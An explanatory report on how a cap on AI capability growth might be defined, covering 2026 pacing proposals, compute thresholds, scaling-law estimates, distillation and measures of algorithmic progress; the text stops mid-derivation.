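# What quantity a cap on AI capability growth would limit

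## What could a cap on AI capability growth mean?

A cap on AI capability growth is a deliberate limit on how fast AI systems may become more capable, or on how capable they may become by a given date. Calls for a cap increased in 2026. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed Pacing the Frontier, an open letter urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In early December, three members of the House of Representatives published a draft bill that would let a federal agency require limits on capability growth. Most people in the debate call this "pacing". Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, uses the word for any intervention that delays developers from reaching a given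 level of capability.

There is no agreed measure of AI capability. Capability means what a system can do when people use it well, which may be more than it usually does or more than its maker allows. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts many benchmarks (standardised tests) on one scale. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies compare perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Because both are only proxies for capability, a cap has to limit some other quantity and rely on capability to follow it. The proposals of 2026 differ mainly in which quantity that is. Nearly four months after the open letter, Leicht (2026) wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what pacing means.

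### From chips to use

A model comes to be able to do something through a series of steps, and a cap could apply at any of them.

An AI company divides the time on its chips between serving customers and making its models more capable. Research compute is the share used to make models more capable, and it covers experiments, AI agents that do research, and training runs. Experiments produce better methods, such as a cleaner mix of data or a more efficient training recipe. Better methods raise software efficiency, which is the amount of capability a unit of training compute produces with the methods of a given date.

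Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train one model, is the usual measure of a training run. A run has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. In reinforcement learning, which follows, it attempts tasks and the training process rewards good attempts. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits this second stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026).

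When the training run ends, nobody yet knows everything the model can do. Its latent capability is ability that it has, or could gain with little extra work, but that no test has yet shown. Testers look for it through elicitation, which means drawing ability out with prompts, tools, extra thinking time or further training. Measured capability is the model's performance in a particular test with particular tools, prompts and effort, so a second team with better tools may well get a higher figure from the same model.

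Running the model then takes inference compute, whether for customers or for the company's own staff. Staff use matters more for growth, because employees rely on new models to write the code and run the experiments behind the next ones. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in June that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems build their own successors, and each generation speeds up the development of the next.

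Each step only loosely determines the next. A company can leave chips idle, use better methods to get the same capability from a smaller training run, or own a strong model that nobody has tested properly. The early steps are the easiest to count but the furthest from what worries people, which is what the finished systems can do.

### Levels and rates, inputs and results

A cap can apply to a level or to a rate, and Pachocki's perplexity figures show the difference. A language model assigns a probability *p* to each next token (a word or piece of a word). The model's log-perplexity, also called its loss, is the average of −log *p* over a long text it has not seen. Better predictors have a lower loss.

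Pachocki's own proposal is a cap on a level. In the passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on common limits, in perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a concrete milestone.

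A cap on a rate would instead restrict how far log-perplexity may fall in a year. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. A drop of 0.02 takes eleven months at the old pace and seven weeks at the new one. A rate cap at the old pace would still let developers pass any given level, but much later, whereas a level cap would let them approach that level at full speed and then stop them there until they met the condition.

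A cap on the rate of growth must specify a starting point and a period, because capability rises in jumps as new models are released. A yearly limit could still allow one large jump in January. In practice, the two kinds of cap overlap, since a cap on the level of capability that rises on a schedule works much like a cap on the rate.

The other choice is whether the cap limits inputs (chips, research compute, training compute), results (a test score, a loss figure, an estimate of risk), or uses. A limit on uses might let a company build a model but not set it to work on AI research. Leicht uses slightly different categories: input limits, speed limits on progress, and "safety gates", standards that a company must meet before it develops further. A gate alone does not cap growth, because a company that clears each one quickly can go as fast as it likes.

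Some numbers in bills are not caps. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Rep. Lori Trahan, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). That figure determines which models and developers the law covers, but a company may train above it.

### Who has asked for a cap, and on what

The signers of the open letter asked Washington to back international work on the technical and regulatory means to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, but they didn't specify what quantity to limit. They argued that intense competitive pressure keeps any company from slowing down alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that pacing was in everyone's interest.

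A week later the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put quantities to the idea. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options for domestic regulation, roughly from the easiest to carry out to the hardest:

| Option | What the rule would limit | Example figure |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All work on improving frontier models | 100% of computing goes to outside customers |
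| Compute shares | Computing left over for capability research | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research |
| Older models only | Which models may help with AI research | Models that finished training at least 9 months ago |
| Risk ceiling | The risk that outside assessors attribute to a company | Less than 1% existential risk per month |

The pause and the compute shares limit inputs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) has since turned the shares into a 15% cap on capability work. The nine-month rule restricts a use. The risk ceiling limits a result, and the group thinks it would probably be the best regime if competent people ran it, because pace is only an "imperfect proxy" for danger. It is also the option most vulnerable to bad judgement, or to a government that wants to punish a particular company.

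Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written two essays on pacing AI. The first, from early autumn, proposed three steps: companies would admit embedded evaluators with employee-like access, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The second, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), from November, outlined five principles for legislation. It lists two principles on speed separately: "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The speed limits concern AI's role in building its successors, as does the waiting period Anthropic is trying out on its new models.

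The draft bill is the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. Their November 19 announcement of an outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), listed safety frameworks, incident reporting and transparency but did not mention a growth limit. The discussion draft, which followed on December 2 according to Targeted News Service, does contain one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes the provision, which would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre, make each company state and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" that go into frontier models.

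Those words contain no unit, figure or period, so CAISI and the companies would choose what to measure. The "or" means that a regulator that found no usable measure of capability could limit computing instead. CAISI could also require specified levels of "meaningful human oversight", and Hashim and colleagues read the two powers together as enough to ban fully automated AI research. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress had passed the draft on the day it appeared, they would not apply before mid-2028. Emergency orders to halt a dangerous model would be available almost at once.

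### Whether to slow down at all

The basic argument for pacing is that making each generation of AI safe takes time, and if the next generation arrives before that work is done, the work fails. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, makes this case in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), and adds that time still matters even if AI systems do most of the safety research. Leicht's version does not depend on catastrophe. Legislators cannot keep up if passing a bill takes longer than a generation of models, and people who defend computer networks need time to adapt to one model's hacking skills before the next model arrives.

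Some opponents reject the premise. The investor David Sacks doubts that recursive self-improvement is coming, and if it isn't, a slowdown delays cures and growth for little benefit. Others accept the danger but expect the remedy to do harm. Carlsmith, who favours restraint in principle, warns that an international regime might concentrate power over AI in few hands, let authoritarian states gain ground, provoke a backlash, or build up an overhang, meaning capability that developers could gain quickly once the cap ended. A great deal of money is also at stake, as Axios put the share of the US stock market tied to AI at roughly 40%. Amodei argues for going slower, but calls stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable.

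Much of the disagreement is about China. The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead at four to eight months, but argues that Chinese developers get much of their progress from American models and algorithms, so they would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. These are one group's estimates, but even if they are right, a purely domestic cap would give people only about a year before China caught up, and its value would depend heavily on how they used that time.

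### Four tests for any candidate

A cap can fail even if everyone agrees on its purpose. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) set three conditions for a limit on computing: restricting the activity should substantially slow AI progress, the rule should still work when companies relabel what they do, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on what counts. They point out that a very simple definition, counting everything an AI company does, meets all three. But it would leave no room for safety research or serving customers.

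Four questions apply to every quantity a cap might limit. Can an outsider measure it in time? Does limiting it slow capability growth? Can it stay low while capability rises? What does it fail to measure?

Measuring the capped quantity is hard, even when that quantity is computing. Lifland argues that nearly any limit on inputs needs verified reports of how a company uses its chips, because the obvious way to evade the limit is to do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. It is also hard to compare companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Under the same unadjusted limit on perplexity per token, Anthropic would therefore appear much closer to the limit than it is. Quarterly reports may also come too late when a figure can move as far in seven weeks as it once did in eleven months.

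Whether a limit slows capability depends on what developers can substitute for the resource it restricts. A company with less computing power can look for better algorithms, and Carlsmith expects algorithmic research to be much harder to restrain than chips, because outsiders can hardly monitor or prevent it. As algorithms improve, any computing power that escapes the cap can produce more capable AI.

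The capped quantity can also stay low without any evasion. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations each to train, and many of them far less, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). These models include ones that pushed the frontier forward, and a cap of 10²⁶ operations per training run would not have stopped any of them.

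A cap would miss any ability that doesn't affect the number it limits. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. A company could hold its loss at an agreed limit, spend a year on reinforcement learning, and report the same loss for a model that had become far better at writing code.

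## Would a limit on training compute hold capability down?

Training compute is usually the first quantity people propose to limit, because a developer knows it before a run begins. The developer can calculate the number of operations from the planned size of the model and the amount of text it will learn from, but can't test the model until it exists. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They write that they would prefer to limit what the trained system can do, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it.

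*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, gives further practical reasons for limiting compute. Compute is an objective measure, and regulators can verify it after training. Very large training runs cost millions of dollars, so a high limit would not affect universities or small companies. Compute and capability have also long risen together, and the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to May 2024.

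### How loss falls as compute grows

The best-known formula for this relationship comes from DeepMind. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted one equation to their final losses:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*L* is the loss on text the model has not seen. *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and *D* is the number of tokens the model trains on. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can predict natural text with certainty. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters and from having limited training text. *A* and *B* set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D*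 grow.

Training takes about 6*ND* operations. For each token, it uses roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore train a larger model only by using less text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the budget, because α and β are nearly equal. That ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues used it to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and the formula is now named after the model.

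The original constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 data points from the colours in one of DeepMind's charts and got a noticeably different fit. DeepMind's fitting program stopped too early because the team had averaged the errors instead of adding them up. The team also rounded two digits off the published value of β. DeepMind's confidence interval for one exponent was so narrow that it would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeats the check and puts the interval at more than forty times the published width. The main finding, that parameters and training text should grow in step, still holds after both corrections.

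For example, if two developers both use 20 tokens per parameter, training a model with *N* parameters takes 120*N*² operations. The compute budget then fixes the size of the model and the amount of text, and the formula gives the loss from those.

| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, published constants | Loss, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 289 billion | 5.8 trillion | 1.85 | 1.91 |
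| 10²⁶ FLOP | 913 billion | 18.3 trillion | 1.80 | 1.88 |

Ten times as much training compute, or about a year and a half of growth at the historical rate, lowers the loss by 0.05 with the published constants and by 0.03 with the corrected ones. These figures extrapolate far beyond DeepMind's fixed-budget experiments, which went no higher than 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse the further they extend beyond the runs used to fit it. Loss also depends on the text and on how a model splits it into tokens, so these figures aren't comparable with Pachocki's 0.68 to 0.70.

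Still, the formula is good enough to show that some companies could cut their training compute without raising their loss. Twenty tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimising training loss on a fixed compute budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, and many companies deliberately train smaller models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run. Suppose a company normally uses 400 tokens per parameter and spends 10²⁵ FLOP. With the corrected constants, the formula implies that it could reach the same loss with less than half the compute by using 20 tokens per parameter. A cap that halved its budget would therefore not have to raise its loss, although the new model would be about three times as large and so more expensive to run.

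### From loss to abilities

Loss is an average over every token in a text, and most tokens have little to do with whether a model can find a software flaw or finish a proof. The same 0.03 fall in loss could come from the model giving every correct token a 3% higher probability, or from one correct token in a hundred becoming twenty times more probable while the rest stay as they were. If those tokens are the steps where a calculation usually goes wrong, the model has gained a new ability.

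Chinchilla took as much compute to train as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times as many parameters, but it predicted text better. It also scored 67.6% on a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla's score was already higher than forecasters had expected from the best model a year later. But better text prediction didn't bring better results in every subject, and Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four of them, including college mathematics and formal logic.

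Some abilities also seem to arrive suddenly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* reports that smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, and that performance then jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Sceptics answer that all-or-nothing scoring makes gradual improvement look sudden. If a task takes ten steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds in 11% of its attempts, while a model that gets each step right 95% of the time succeeds in 60%.

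The sceptics may well be right about the cause, but that doesn't help someone setting a cap. People mostly care whether a model completes a task, just as they judge a self-driving car by how often it crashes. A regulator who knew the exact loss of next year's 10²⁶ FLOP model would still have to test it to find out what it could do.

### Counting the operations

The European Commission (2025), in *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, accepts two ways of estimating training compute. A company can use the 6*ND* formula or multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, training took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which have a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At an assumed 50% of peak, that comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

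Training compute is easy to calculate, and the Commission accepts an error margin of 30%. That margin matters near a threshold, since a model reported at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used almost 1.2 × 10²⁵.

Agreeing on which operations to count is harder. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* finds no agreed standard and reports that estimates of training compute usually cover only the final pretraining run. This practice dates from when later stages took far less computing than pretraining. The Commission asks companies to count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and the generation of private synthetic data (training material produced by another model). If a company generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computing for all 100. It may leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and research that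 only teaches its staff better methods.

California's law also counts the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The summary does not mention synthetic data.

How much these differences matter depends on how a model's compute is divided between the stages, and companies publish little about that. Even for total training compute, Scher and colleagues could find confident estimates for only some notable models. Suppose a company spends 6 × 10²⁵ operations on pretraining, 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning and 2 × 10²⁵ on private synthetic data. Its total is 6 × 10²⁵ if only pretraining counts, 9 × 10²⁵ if reinforcement learning is included, and 1.1 × 10²⁶ if the synthetic data is included as well. The model would exceed a legal ceiling of 10²⁶ only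 by the third count.

A company could easily get around a limit that counted only pretraining by moving its computing into reinforcement learning. A cumulative count would include both, but it is harder to audit. In pretraining, every token goes through the same steps, so an inspector can calculate the total from the number of parameters (*N*) and training tokens (*D*). In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempts and may learn from only some of them, so an inspector would need detailed logs to calculate the total.

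### The thresholds of 2026

Two well-known legal thresholds are in force, and neither is a ceiling. The ceilings exist only as proposals.

| Rule | Threshold | What happens above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes "systemic risk" and adds duties | In force, with fines possible since August |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents | In force |
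| Aguirre's "gate closure" | 10²⁷ FLOP | Training is forbidden | Proposal |
| MIRI's draft treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP | Training is forbidden | Proposal |

In the EU, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks if it has trained, is training or plans to train a model for the European market that exceeds the threshold. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 and enforcement began in August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated this October. The EU amended the AI Act in May 2026, mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk systems such as AI in regulated products.

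California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that no California law yet sets a standard that a frontier model must meet before release. That may change, since in September the governor ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory independent verification and kill switches. In November his office announced next steps in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, which cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

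The MIRI draft is much stricter. The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The draft would separately limit further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, because by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit and had released many of them for anyone to download.

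To make the ban enforceable, the treaty would also forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. A cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. They concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist.

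### How many models would a fixed threshold catch?

More models exceed a fixed threshold each year, as companies buy more and faster chips. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They assumed that computing for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, that 30% to 40% of it would go into training models for release, and that companies would keep dividing training compute between large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecast for the total number of models released by each date, with the 90% interval in brackets.

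| Threshold | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

By Kumar and Manning's median figures, a worldwide cap of 10²⁶ FLOP from the start of 2027 would block 57 models over two years. The true number could be higher, because they used a database of notable models. It could also be lower, because their forecast dates from April 2025 and assumes that the models companies release will keep growing. McCandlish's disclosure about the 2026 Claude models suggests that at least one leading company has not followed that pattern.

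Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest one so far. It would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year, which would suit a regulator with a fixed staff. But the threshold couldn't work as a cap, because it rises whenever someone trains a larger model.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger model, the teacher. These outputs are the teacher's answers and sometimes the probability it gave to every possible next word. The student's FLOP count doesn't include the computing that went into the teacher, so the student can be much more capable than a model trained on raw text with the same number of FLOP.

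Existing definitions differ on whether the student's total includes the compute used to train the teacher. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company may leave it out. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP and would count it in full.

The two methods can give very different totals. For example, a teacher model with a trillion parameters might take 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Generating a trillion tokens of private training data with it would take about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training a student on them would take another 5 × 10²⁴. By the Commission's method, the student's total would be 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. By Aguirre's, which includes the teacher's training, it would be about 2.1 × 10²⁶, or some thirty times as much.

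Aguirre's count follows capability more closely, but it is hard to apply to a student model whose teacher model belongs to another developer. A company that collects answers from a competitor's public service may not know how much compute went into the model behind them. AI-generated text is also widespread online, and the Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public data.

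Distillation weakens a universal ceiling less than it weakens a threshold that only triggers duties, because a ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP also bans new teachers above that level. But developers could still use larger teachers that already exist, or that someone trains in a country outside the agreement. MIRI's limit on further training would not stop a developer from training a new student, at just under 10²⁴ FLOP, on the outputs of a far larger model from 2025. The inspectors would see the training data before the run, though, and could refuse to approve it.

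### Many runs under one limit

A limit on each run also does little to restrict what a company can do with many runs. It could train ten specialist models, for coding, chemistry, persuasion and so on, at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each. That would use 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total without any run reaching 10²⁵. If the company merged their parameters into one model, the Commission's rule would add up the compute used to train them. But if it kept the models separate and sent each request to the one best suited to it, there would be no merged model to count. The Chinchilla formula gives no reason to think that ten such models would match the general ability of one model trained with ten times the compute, but they might still match it at the tasks people worry about.

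Several companies could also train the same model in turn, each adding too little compute to become responsible for it under the EU rules. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for it only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The MIRI draft has a similar weakness if read literally, because it limits further training per run, not in total. But its inspectors would know about every run above 10²² FLOP and could refuse the next one.

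Experiments are probably the most important omission. Before a large run, a company makes many small ones to find out which data and methods work best. The Commission leaves exploratory research out of the total, and Aguirre leaves out trials that people look at and discard. These exclusions make sense for describing one model, but a cap that used them would let a company use ten times as much compute on experiments and apply what it learned to a largest run of the same size. Only a limit on the whole company's compute would restrict this.

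### A filter or a ceiling

People who defend compute thresholds mostly argue that they pick out models worth a closer look, not that FLOP measure capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* calls a threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and Kumar and Manning cite a similar argument from Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler. The EU can correct mistakes in both directions. A company can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can designate a model that does not meet the threshold (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

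This is a good defence of the existing laws, although a filter can also fail. If McCandlish counted operations the way California does, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were not "frontier models" under SB 53, even though some of them led the field. The law includes a warning that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks (California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025)).

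Specialised models can be dangerous with a tiny fraction of the compute used to train large general-purpose models. When researchers used MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to search for toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, tried to account for this by setting a threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold.

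The defence does not apply to a cap. After a filter selects a model, someone tests it, and the tests can correct the first guess. A cap forbids the training run, so there is no model to test, and nobody further examines the models that stay below the cap. The limit therefore has to be right without later tests to correct it, or low enough that an error does little harm.

Scher and colleagues propose a deliberately low limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of what it took to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the 2025 frontier. They chose a low limit because they expect better algorithms and data to make models trained with that much compute more capable before any treaty could start. Their treaty would also restrict research into new training methods, because better algorithms could keep raising capability even if training compute were fixed.

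## Can better algorithms be counted in the limit?

Effective compute is an attempt to count better methods as well as raw operations. It is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, measured in the FLOP of a reference year. If today's methods need 10²⁵ operations to match a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ last year, a run of 10²⁵ today has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ in last year's FLOP.

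Suppose a law forbids training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP while algorithmic efficiency triples each year. After two years, a run at the limit would achieve as much as a run of 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have at the start, so effective compute could still grow ninefold under the fixed limit. To hold effective compute at 10²⁶ FLOP, the law would have to lower the limit to a ninth of its original value over those two years.

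Threefold a year is a common estimate of algorithmic progress, but the true rate is very uncertain. In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold, in Epoch's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

| Efficiency gain per year | Worth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run after two years | FLOP limit that would hold effective compute at 10²⁶ |
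|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end) | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 3× | 9 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 10× (best guess) | 10²⁸ | 10²⁴ |
| 50× (high end) | 2.5 × 10²⁹ | 4 × 10²² |

At the low end, the flat limit allows about as much growth in two years as bigger training runs used to produce in one, and at the high end it hardly limits growth. A regulator who wanted no growth would have to pick a figure from a range whose highest value is 625 times its lowest.

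### How fast do methods improve?

Researchers infer software efficiency by comparing models from different years, and for many of those models they have to guess the training compute.

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known size, training text, date and loss. Then they took the Chinchilla formula and replaced the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D* with "effective" quantities that grow with the calendar:

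$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{\alpha'(Y - Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{\beta'(Y - Y_0)}$$

*Y* is the year of the model and *Y*₀ is the reference year. The rates α′ and β′ come from fitting the formula to the data. A later model counts as if it had more parameters and more text than it really had. By this method, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold reduction a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range, roughly two- to sixfold, citing a 2024 study.

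If the rate held from 2014 to 2023, the total gain would be about 22,000-fold. Ho and colleagues warned against taking that figure at face value because they had not seen a gain of even 10,000-fold in their data.

Their formula also assumes that every developer has equally good methods in a given year. Parker Whitfill objects in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) that companies choose how much compute to buy after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. If the companies with the best methods also buy the most chips, the fit can't properly separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. Ho accepts the criticism and says the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that developers differ by up to 61-fold in the compute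 they need for a given capability. Improvements shared by all developers came to 7.5-fold, while compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold.

Newer estimates mostly use benchmark scores instead of loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale, so that models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same one. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI draft treaty, tracked the least compute any model had used to reach each score level and measured how fast it fell. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the price of running a model at a given score, which fell five- to tenfold a year. After restricting the data to open models and dividing out the fall in hardware prices, it attributes about threefold a year to algorithms.

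| Estimate | What it compares | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8×–6.3× |
| *The Price of Progress* | Price of running a model at a given score | 3× | – |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Position on a scale built from many tests | 6× | 2×–50× |
| Epoch AI | Ho's judgement of all the evidence | 10× | 2×–50× |
| MIRI | Least compute that reached each score level | 60× (mean), 16× (median) | 2×–200× |

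(The ranges for the Rosetta Stone and MIRI figures, and MIRI's median, are as Ho reports them.)

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that three sources agree on a halving time of six to eight months: the 2024 study, *The Price of Progress*, and Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the 2024 study measures the compute needed to reach a given loss, *The Price of Progress* measures the price of running a model, and Amodei's figure is an executive's estimate. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but still thinks a gain of several-fold a year is likely. All of these estimates predate the speed-up that METR found at OpenAI.

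Ho suspects that most of the measured gain comes from better training data, including synthetic data and distillation, rather than from better algorithms. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the teacher's training compute. The usual FLOP count leaves out the teacher's compute, so the saving looks like a gain in efficiency. Aguirre proposes adding the teacher's compute to the student's total. A rule that did this and then applied a multiplier estimated partly from distilled models would count the same gain twice.

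Distillation also helps to explain why the highest estimates may exaggerate how much progress a flat limit would allow. A distilled student reaches, with little compute, a level that some larger model has already reached, and Scher's figure measures this kind of catching up. The strongest model under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP has no stronger teacher to learn from, so the figure doesn't imply that this model would gain sixtyfold in a year.

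### Gains that grow with scale

The multiplication used to calculate effective compute assumes that a better method saves the same share of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* using the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to rise to match the benefit of an improvement.

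The experiments replaced the modern components of a small transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The combined gain over an LSTM, the main earlier design, was 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

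Then they trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The transformer reached an easy loss target with 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, and a harder one with 29 times less. They extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets of about 10²² FLOP and got a total gain of 3,360-fold from all the improvements they considered. The move to transformers and the Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters and training text made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only about twentyfold.

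A little algebra shows why such a gain has no single multiplier. Let *R* be the part of the loss that training can still remove, and suppose it falls with compute *C* as *R* = *aC*<sup>−*p*</sup> under the old method and *R* = *bC*<sup>−*q*</sup> under the new one. The compute-equivalent gain *f* is the number for which the new method with *C*/*f* operations matches the old method with *C*. Setting the two losses equal gives

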